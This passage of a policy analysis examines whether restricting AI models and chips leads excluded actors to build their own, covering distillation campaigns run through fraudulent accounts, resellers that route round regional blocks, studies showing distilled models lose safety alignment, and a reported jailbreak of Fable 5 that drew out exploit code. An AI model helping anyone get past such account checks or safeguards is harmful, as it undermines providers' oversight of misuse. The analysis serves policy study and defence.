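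| Replica | Withheld model | Months after the original's announcement | Terms of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGPT-2 | GPT-2 | 6 | Weights free to download |
| GPT-J, EleutherAI's 6-billion-parameter model | GPT-3 | 12 | Any use |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3 | 20 | Any use |
| OPT-175B | GPT-3 | 23 | Non-commercial research, on application |
| BLOOM | GPT-3 | 25 | Licence bans listed harmful uses |
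| Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 2 | 4 | Licence bans listed harmful uses |

OpenAI dropped the DALL-E 2 waiting list five weeks after the release of Stable Diffusion. It had been admitting more users all summer, so competition may only have sped up the decision.

### What Chinese users did after the regional blocks

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would start blocking their API traffic on 9 July. It had never officially served China, but developers there had been connecting through servers abroad. Microsoft still offered OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese businesses through its own cloud service.

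Chinese AI companies competed for the displaced customers within days. Zhipu offered them 150 million free tokens (words or parts of words) and help moving their software. Alibaba offered 22 million free tokens, and Baidu promised free use of its main model, matching the scale of each customer's previous OpenAI use. These companies had been in a price war since May, so they might have made similar offers to new customers anyway.

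Use of Chinese models rose quickly, but it is hard to say how much OpenAI's block contributed. Baidu reported about 200 million API calls a day to its Ernie models in spring 2024, 600 million in August and 1.5 billion in early November. However, Baidu had made two of those models free in May, and use kept growing rapidly long after OpenAI's former customers would have had to move. The Chinese companies did not report how many of their new users had come from OpenAI.

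The 2025 block affected companies that had been paying for Claude through subsidiaries outside China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they might distill Claude to improve their own models. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so some of the excluded firms must have been using Claude heavily. Zhipu again advertised to the excluded firms, this time offering free tokens and a coding subscription much cheaper than Claude's.

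ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had several substitutes when its coding tool Trae lost access to Claude in November 2025. Users outside China could switch to models from OpenAI and Google as well as Chinese ones. ByteDance also released its own new coding model that month, but it had been developing models since 2023. Losing access to Claude may have made the project more urgent without being the reason for it.

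### Training a model or adopting an open one

An excluded user who still wants a capable model can train one, adopt an open-weight model, buy access to the restricted model through a reseller, or distil it. Many more users adopt a model than train one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and Gomes adds that many people now adapt existing models instead of just running them. Many of the models on Hugging Face are small variants of others, and most of their users had not lost access to anything, so the total is far higher than the number of people who turned to open models because of a restriction.

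The open-weight alternatives are good enough for many purposes. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026, about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting new flaws. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that studies internet policy, businesses adopted Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 because it was cheap. Those businesses may never have lost access to an American model.

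Running an open-weight model privately removes most oversight. If users instead rent the model from a hosting company, that company can keep logs and enforce rules, but it may know little about the model's dangers and have less reason to look for misuse than a developer whose name is on the product.

Training a model moves oversight to the new developer and its government, which could mean less scrutiny or more, depending on the country. There is little sign that either regional block led anyone to start training models. For example, the seven Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of distilling Claude had all released their own models before the 2025 exclusion. Some may have chosen the home market because American companies had never served it, but they made that choice before the blocks.

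### Buying resold access

Resellers give excluded users access to the restricted model itself by passing their requests through large networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the whole market, but Anthropic has published some cases. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude through resellers to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Claude wrote about 2.4 million of the studio's messages in two weeks. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity that it linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research projects. Most were civilian science, although a few could have served both medicine and weapons.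 The researchers wanted Claude's help with work they were already doing, and getting round a block was far easier than training a model.

Resale weakens oversight but does not end it, because the provider still receives each request and its safeguards still apply, even though it does not know who is asking. In one case, a researcher outside the United States disguised their location to use Claude in work on dangerous bird flu viruses. Anthropic's biological safeguards blocked such work on its stronger models, so the researcher spent several weeks using two weaker ones. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. If the researcher had downloaded an open-weight model, Anthropic would not have known about the project.

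Resale also creates a new risk for customers. Some resellers save the conversations that pass through their accounts and sell them to AI developers. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts, and that MiniMax, another developer, set up its own reseller behind a shell company, apparently to collect them.

Criminals use resellers as well. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reported a marked rise since September 2026 in attacks by people using AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency did not say how many used each. It said the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary security measures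 would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

The NCSC report is good evidence that attackers can find substitutes for official access. It is weaker evidence that restrictions drove them to those substitutes, because attackers might choose an open model to save money or leave fewer traces. It does not support the claim that excluded actors build their own models, since these attackers used models that other people had trained.

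### Distilling a restricted model

A developer that distils another company's model is partly building a model and partly copying one. It still needs chips, engineers and a model to train, but it gets some of its training data from the other model's outputs. Developers also routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Fortune (2026) observed that it is hard to say where illicit distillation ends and standard industry practice begins.

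In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

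Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

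The daily averages assume that each developer was active throughout the period. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

These figures are the best available measure of distillation, but they come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter and has long supported export controls on chips. The rise since February may also partly reflect better detection. Not every exchange produced training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers, and that Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. Some people who appeared to have switched to a Chinese model were therefore still using an American one.

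Even so, the scale of the campaigns weakens the idea that excluded developers simply replaced American models with independent work. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers' rapid progress depended in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. If that is right, an effective block would have slowed them. The existing blocks made distillation more expensive and less convenient, but Alibaba quickly moved to a second set of accounts when Anthropic banned the first.

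Tighter safeguards worked better. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which only vetted customers can use. Zhipu tried to use Claude Fable to improve its models' cyber abilities and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because its staff thought they were less protected. One supplier's restriction may therefore do little if an excluded developer can get similar answers from a competitor.

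Distillation would probably have happened without regional blocks. Anthropic's terms forbid even permitted customers from training competing models on Claude's answers, so a Chinese developer with an official account would still have had to break the rules. An official account would have made distillation easier, but Anthropic would have known more about who the developer was.

### Whether a distilled model inherits safeguards

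Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to models that unauthorised developers distil from it. This is true of account checks and the separate programs that screen requests, because they are not part of the model and copying its answers cannot reproduce them. Claude's tendency to refuse harmful requests could carry over, but only if the training data includes refusals. A developer that wants Claude's coding ability will mostly collect answers to coding questions, which probably include few refusals.

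Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning is useful for almost everything.

Experiments by other researchers mostly support the finding that safeguards are easy to lose. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a small general model on the answers of a medical model. They then gave 50 harmful medical prompts to the original small model, the medical model and the newly trained model. The original small model gave unsafe answers to 23, the medical model to 33 and the newly trained model to 43. The small model had lost much of its own caution in training without learning the medical model's. However, the medical model was not very safe to begin with, so the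 test cannot show how much caution a model would lose by learning from a well-protected frontier model.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar loss of safety in several model families, even though the training tasks were harmless. The loss was worse with some prompt templates, the fixed text that developers put around each request. *DART* (2026) also found that safety did not carry over automatically, and suggests that a student model learns the task shown in its teacher model's outputs but misses limits that those outputs never make explicit.

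But a developer can transfer safety to a distilled model if it tries to. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers trained a student model on a teacher they had made refuse nearly everything. The student became safer without copying the teacher's refusal of harmless requests. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that one model's safety score improved by 25.3% after it trained on answers from a different family of models, although its reasoning got worse. The distillation method also matters. *aiXamine* (2026) compared two distilled versions of the same Qwen model. One performed better than the original on deliberately misleading inputs, while the other, which was trained on output from DeepSeek's R1, performed much worse. This is only indirect evidence about safeguards against misuse, because handling misleading inputs is a different skill from refusing harmful requests.

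A distilled model's safeguards therefore depend mainly on what its new developer adds. Direct tests of the finished model are better evidence of those safeguards than the fact that it was distilled. Exclusion does remove one way for the supplier to influence them, since a supplier that licensed distillation could require the customer to test the new model and restore its safeguards, but it can't impose those terms on a developer that uses fake accounts.

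### How often restriction led to new training

Of the five restrictions, two clearly led someone to train a new model. The Brown students copied GPT-2 because OpenAI had withheld it, and the closure of GPT-3 was an important motive for EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience. Closure may also have influenced Stable Diffusion through its training data. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 regional block seems to have led to a new developer, although both gave existing developers a chance to win customers.

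Substitution followed both regional blocks, and it involved far more people than training new models did. The ratio can't be calculated precisely, partly because the evidence would not include secret training projects and partly because few companies report why their customers came to them. But the known cases of new training after the early closures involve a handful of organisations, while a single reseller could run thousands of accounts.

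Cost probably explains much of the change since 2022. Two students could copy GPT-2 with $50,000 of rented computing. Woodward and Rogoyski consider a cluster of 100,000 chips typical for frontier work in 2026, and buying one costs at least 60,000 times what the students spent on renting. Excluded users also have better alternatives now. No free model was as good as the full GPT-2 when OpenAI first withheld it, but a company that lost access to Claude in 2025 could choose among several capable open-weight models the same day.

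The regional blocks could still have increased training indirectly, because a customer who moves from OpenAI to Zhipu is paying a Chinese company that trains its own models. That extra revenue would support the critics' claim if it let Chinese developers train better models than they otherwise could have, but the companies have not published the figures needed to tell.

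## Chip controls and the growth of China's open-weight models

The Chinese companies that gained customers because of the regional blocks had been training models for years, and for most of that time they had trouble buying chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese developers have since become the main suppliers of capable open-weight models. Chip shortages probably influenced how these developers built and released their models, and still seem to hold them back. There is only weak evidence that the controls caused the open releases, although critics of restriction often attribute China's lead in open-weight models to them.

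### Four years of changing rules

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The October 2022 controls required a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, which exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A year later the United States extended the controls to those chips, and Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20. In December 2024 the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to get data quickly, and put 140 more Chinese organisations on the Entity List.

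The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the rules on chip exports to China. In 2025 it began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20, then approved sales that August in return for 15% of the proceeds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), Trump announced in December that China could also buy the H200, Nvidia's second-best AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. Officials would consider applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Exports of a chip to China could not exceed half of its sales to American users, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips first. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that they still needed licences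 to supply Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The US Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, exporters need a licence for chips that they know will go to a data centre providing Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the power of 760 H100s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 2.7 times that much computing power to train its V3 model. Data centres already providing such services have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, according to the law firm Morrison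 Foerster, so it is too early to measure the rule's effects.

### Losing chips and losing a model

Chip controls restrict the means of building a model, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens when governments or companies restrict the models themselves. If Chinese models improve despite the controls, that is better evidence about China's capacity to build them (the second link in the critics' argument) than about whether being denied access gave it the motive.

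Chip controls mainly affect developers, while model restrictions mainly affect customers, who may then turn to a domestic developer. Because OpenAI and Anthropic never officially served China, there is no recent period in which Chinese developers faced chip controls but their customers had open access to the leading American models.

Chip controls offer a test of induced innovation. If chips are hard to replace, a shortage should lead developers to look for ways to get more out of each one.

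### Code copying around four policy events

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for such responses in Chinese policy documents, open-model releases, activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, AI research papers, the company affiliations of the papers' authors, and US patents.

Their main test used forking, which means copying someone else's GitHub project into one's own account, usually to use or modify it. They counted forks within five weeks of four American policy events:

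- the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022
- the first controls on advanced chips, on 7 October 2022
- the expanded controls of 17 October 2023
- the further controls of 2 December 2024

For each group of projects, Jin and colleagues subtracted the average number of forks in the week before the event from the average in each later week. Weekly forks rose by 143 per 1,000 language-model projects among developers they associated with China, and by 12 per 1,000 among those they associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the controls that directly limited access to computing power. To check that Chinese developers weren't simply copying more code of every kind, the researchers compared the results with those for projects unrelated to language models.

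They describe this pattern as consistent with a response to US policy, and the data can't support a much stronger claim. GitHub does not reliably record where its users live, so they inferred location from the time of day. They assigned forks made before 18:00 to China and later ones to the United States, so the "China" group covers 18 hours of the day. If the timestamps are in UTC, as GitHub's usually are, those hours include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. The longer period also collects more forks, so equal percentage growth everywhere would appear as a larger absolute increase in China, three times the US increase if forks were spread evenly over the day. The reported increase for China was about 12 times the US increase, so the method probably exaggerated the difference but is unlikely to have created all of it.

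The dates cause problems as well. The week before the October 2022 controls largely coincided with China's National Day holiday, so Chinese developers would probably have copied more code when they returned to work even if the United States had done nothing. Around the other events, programmers may have been responding to new models. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 13 days after the CHIPS Act, and DeepSeek released V3 24 days after the December 2024 controls. The CHIPS Act is also an odd choice of event, because it mainly subsidised chip factories in the United States.

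Jin and colleagues found a second change in research papers. After the 2022 controls, China's output rose relative to America's on topics such as compressing models, fine-tuning them efficiently and running them on phones, as induced innovation would predict. But they compared the number of papers on these topics rather than the topics' share of each country's papers. Suppose Chinese researchers wrote 1,000 AI papers a quarter before the controls and 2,000 afterwards, with 10% about efficiency both times, while American output stayed the same. China's output of efficiency papers would rise by 100 a quarter relative to America's, even though its researchers' priorities had not changed. Chinese AI research did grow quickly in these years, which probably explains some of the measured shift.

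Even if American policy caused the forking, copying a project is much more like adopting an open-weight model than training one. The study is therefore better evidence that restrictions encourage people to use open models than that they create new developers.

### Four model families

The histories of individual developers show more about motive. These are the best-known Chinese families of open-weight models:

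| Family | Developer | Known training chips | Release choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 2,048 H800s for V3 (2024) | Open weights for its main models since 2023 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Mostly undisclosed | Many open models since 2023, but its largest model of 2025 stayed closed |
| Kimi | Moonshot | H800s for K2 (2025) | Closed chatbot from 2023, first large open model in July 2025 |
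| GLM | Zhipu, also called Z.ai | A100s for GLM-130B (2022), Huawei chips for GLM-Image (2026) | Open in 2022, a mixture of open and closed in 2024, mostly open from 2025 |

DeepSeek is the clearest example of a developer adapting to the controls. It trained V3 on the H800, the chip Nvidia had slowed down for China, and wrote its software to reduce the time chips spent waiting for data from one another. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces the computing required. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, a figure that excludes earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases.

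The developers' stated reasons for publishing weights mostly have little to do with chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage and that publishing helps a company attract talent. Justin Wong, an engineer at Moonshot, said that an open K2 would get far more attention than a closed one and that outsiders would quickly improve the software around it. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so a popular free model can bring it paying customers.

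Zhipu's first large model, GLM-130B, fits the critics' argument better, but it was a response to a closed model rather than to the chip controls. Zhipu and Tsinghua University released it in August 2022, two months before the controls, in an attempt to publish a model at least as good as GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had withheld.

These models trail the closed American ones by more on some tasks than on others. Jin and colleagues cite the Stanford AI Index, which reported in 2025 that the gap between the best open and closed models had narrowed from 8% to 1.7% on some benchmarks. The gap was much wider in the July 2026 tests of Kimi K3 on browser flaws.

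### Who uses the Chinese models

Adoption has been fast, but no single measure captures it well. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite shares of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers use many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz studied that traffic and reported in December 2025 that Chinese open-weight models accounted for 1.2% of tokens in one week of late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. The average over the year was about 13%.

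OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who like to compare models and prices. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and these figures exclude that use. A share of tokens also differs from a share of users or spending, because one automated coding program can use as many tokens as thousands of people asking short questions. The figures also don't show why customers chose Chinese models. Most of them could have used American models too, so low prices are a more likely reason than exclusion.

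Jin and colleagues found that researchers in China and the United States mentioned Chinese open models in their papers at broadly similar rates. But Qwen and DeepSeek hardly appeared in American patents, while Llama (Meta's open-weight family), ChatGPT and Claude appeared often. Jin and colleagues suspect that company lawyers prefer not to disclose the use of Chinese models. If so, patents understate that use.

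Data on which models developers build on are also mixed. In leaderboard data up to March 2025, Jin and colleagues counted 207 models derived from a small version of Qwen and 55 from a similar Llama model. Among somewhat larger base models, Llama had 287 derivatives and Qwen had 33. Both families were freely available, so developers probably chose between them based on quality, convenience and timing.

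### Other reasons China built and shared models

China intended to lead in AI long before it lost access to the best chips. The government's 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and listed openness and open source among its basic principles. China had also adopted a national plan in 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry. Jin and colleagues found that both the Chinese and American governments had endorsed open-source AI before the chip controls. The other benefits to China of building its own AI rather than buying it were therefore probably large enough to justify building, even without the threat of a cut-off.

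Meta's open releases also made it easier for Chinese developers to start. Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, and DeepSeek's first large language model largely followed its design. Meta had no trouble buying chips but still published weights while it was behind OpenAI, which suggests that a company in second place may choose openness for commercial reasons. If few people would pay for its models, it gives up much less by publishing the weights than a leader that can charge high prices, and it may gain users and free improvements to its software.

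This explanation fits the Chinese companies' behaviour better than the chip controls do. The companies all came under the same controls in 2022, but their release policies differed for years. Baidu defended closed models until early 2025, when it announced that it would publish the weights of its Ernie 4.5 model. Moonshot released its first large open model that July. Both changed their policies soon after DeepSeek's R1 showed how much attention an open model could win. Alibaba kept its largest 2025 model closed, as a follower might if it expected customers to pay for the model.

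The controls could still have made openness more attractive. A developer short of chips cannot serve millions of foreign users, but if it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own chips. Chinese policy documents also link open source to technological self-reliance, which American restrictions have made more valuable. These are good reasons to think the controls contributed, but they do not show that DeepSeek or Alibaba would have kept its models closed, or not built them, if it could have bought as many H100s as it wanted.

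### Signs that chips still limit Chinese developers

Critics of the controls point out that Chinese developers have made good models with the chips they were allowed to buy. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examines Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Tencent trained on H20s. Tencent made up for the weaker chips with efficient software. For example, it stored numbers with fewer digits where it could and split the model's data across many chips so that no chip had to hold all of it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that such advances have eroded the American advantage and that hardware controls are futile.

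Hunyuan-Large is good evidence that a capable company can work around a chip threshold, but weaker evidence that the controls have no effect. An H20 has about 15% of the processing power of an H100 by the measure used in the American rules, although it has more memory than a standard H100. Tencent therefore needed more chips or more time than an American company would have. American developers can also use most of the same efficiency methods on more and better chips. Tencent was not limited to the H20 either, since Gupta and colleagues found that its researchers had used A100s and H100s in other projects. They also describe how Chinese companies have obtained restricted chips by stockpiling, smuggling and renting.

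Chinese developers have often complained about a lack of computing power. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In the technical report for its V3.2 model, published in December 2025, DeepSeek said the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Qwen, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. These complaints came from several companies, including DeepSeek at the height of its success, which makes them harder to dismiss as excuses for weaker products.

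Chinese chips have not made up for the shortfall caused by export controls. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips and going back to Nvidia's. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts see high-bandwidth memory as the main obstacle to making more Chinese chips, and that China has been pressing the United States to relax its controls on that memory. Zhipu trained its image generator, GLM-Image, on Huawei chips, but an image generator needs much less computing power than a frontier language model.

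Some of China's chip shortage results from its own government's choices, not American controls. After the United States approved the H20 for sale in 2025, Chinese officials raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. They may have been protecting domestic chip makers or trying to bargain for something better.

The controls therefore seem to have slowed China's developers without stopping them, much as the restrictions on computer sales may have slowed the Soviet Union. AsiaOne reported in October 2026 that the chip controls had so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but that Chinese companies were finding ways to narrow the gap. For the critics' argument, this means a well-resourced excluded actor can build strong models even under restrictions aimed directly at its ability to do so. It does not show whether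 China built them because it was excluded.

### If China closes its own models

Many users outside China now depend on models that the Chinese government could restrict. In July 2026, Chinese officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne. On 16 October the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control list. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3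 Weights Go Public* (2026).

The proposal would not end open releases. It does not cover technology that developers have already published, and the commerce ministry promised simpler licensing for new open-source exports. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster and cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) quotes the same account as saying that AI companies could carry on their commercial work as usual. Zhipu also published the weights of GLM-5.3 that month. But requiring companies to register before releasing a model gives officials a chance to object. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that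 Beijing is showing that it could stop the flow of open models, and that start-ups and research institutions abroad would suffer even more than the Chinese industry if it did.

A Chinese cut-off would take effect more slowly than the American order of June 2026. Anyone who had downloaded a model could keep running it, but its developer would no longer supply better versions. A company that only used the model to sort documents or answer routine questions might not notice for years, but one that used it to find flaws in its own software would fall behind attackers with newer tools much sooner.

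Users could also move to the Chinese developers' APIs, which the draft leaves open. They would then have to send their data to the provider and risk having it close their accounts, two problems that many of them had avoided by running open weights.

Some of these users might then train their own models. In the earlier build-or-buy example, building became worthwhile only once the free alternative had lost much of its quality. But most users could switch to open-weight models from American or European developers, if those kept up. The Singaporean and Emirati teams that built on Qwen would be better placed than most to train their own, since both have trained models from scratch. But Singapore's team has since moved to using other developers' base models, so it might choose another developer's model instead.

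Such a cut-off would be a clearer test of the critics' claim than the chip controls have been, because many of the affected developers can still buy American chips. Singapore would be harder to interpret because, since November 2026, exporters have needed an American licence to send advanced chips there, unless the buyer is a qualifying US-headquartered company.

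## The June 2026 cut-off of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

China has so far only prepared to restrict its models. The United States went further in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to withhold its two newest models from all foreigners, and within hours nobody anywhere could use either one. The order affected allies as well as rivals. Because its date is known, we can check which responses came before it and which came after. But the cut-off was short, and the people who lost access could still use almost every other model on the market, which limits how large a response we should expect.

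### From the letter to the return of access

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model with different safeguards, as did the later 5.2 versions. Fable 5 went on general sale, but only members of Project Glasswing could use the less restricted Mythos 5. In that programme, selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find flaws in important software.

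The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). "Foreign person" includes foreigners living in the United States unless they are permanent residents, so the order also applied to some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violating the order, according to the Miami Herald.

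The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so most customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before. However, Woodward and Rogoyski note that some businesses had already built the new models into their work and had to stop mid-task.

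Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff, or to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. All the approved organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over which foreign partners could use Mythos 5.

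Americans and foreigners both went without Fable 5, so its withdrawal didn't put foreign companies at a disadvantage to American rivals. Mythos 5 is a better example of exclusion, because from late June some American companies could use it to check their software while foreign companies could not.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. That day, an official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, possibly within weeks (see Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused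 to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model". Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) quotes Sacks and relays a Semafor report, from one unnamed source, that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos 5.

These explanations would justify different restrictions. A government that needs a few weeks to repair its systems has reason to briefly delay access for everyone. Suspected Chinese access would justify investigating particular accounts, but hardly excluding Britain and Japan. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed it, according to S&P Global (2026).

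Amazon reported the jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic called this routine defensive work. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

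If those results are right, foreign attackers could have got the same help elsewhere, and the order did nothing to prevent it. But Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, and its tests covered only the tasks in Amazon's report. A more powerful jailbreak of Fable 5 might have exposed much more of what Mythos 5 can do, since the two share the same underlying model. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of task.

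Anthropic also objected that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard were applied to every developer. It wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. The cut-off therefore led to tighter safeguards on the restricted model, a benefit that critics tend to leave out.

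### Whether it could happen again

The motive to build depends on whether users expect another cut-off. In the earlier build-or-buy example, losing access for 19 days cost very little, but building could become worthwhile if users came to think a lasting cut-off was much more likely.

The legal basis for the order was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets officials require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to the whole world. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export.

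Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt "releases" a model to the user, who never sees its weights or source code. The government could argue that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers, but the essay notes that the rules on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order.

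A court might therefore block a similar order, but officials still believe they can issue one. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Foreign users also have to consider that Congress may change the law. Mayer Brown notes that a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would explicitly let the bureau regulate remote access.

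### Whether the UK's AI Security Institute lost access

Chatham House argues that restricting foreign access also shuts out safety institutes outside the United States, which weakens the evidence about AI risks. The most important example is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had tested both models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic also lists AISI among the organisations that tested Fable 5's safeguards.

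AISI probably lost access on 12 June, because Lutnick's order covered its foreign staff and Anthropic disabled the models for all customers. This is an inference from the order's terms, since the minister did not say whether AISI could still use the models and Chatham House does not mention AISI. AISI had already done its pre-release testing, so any loss of access would have affected only later work.

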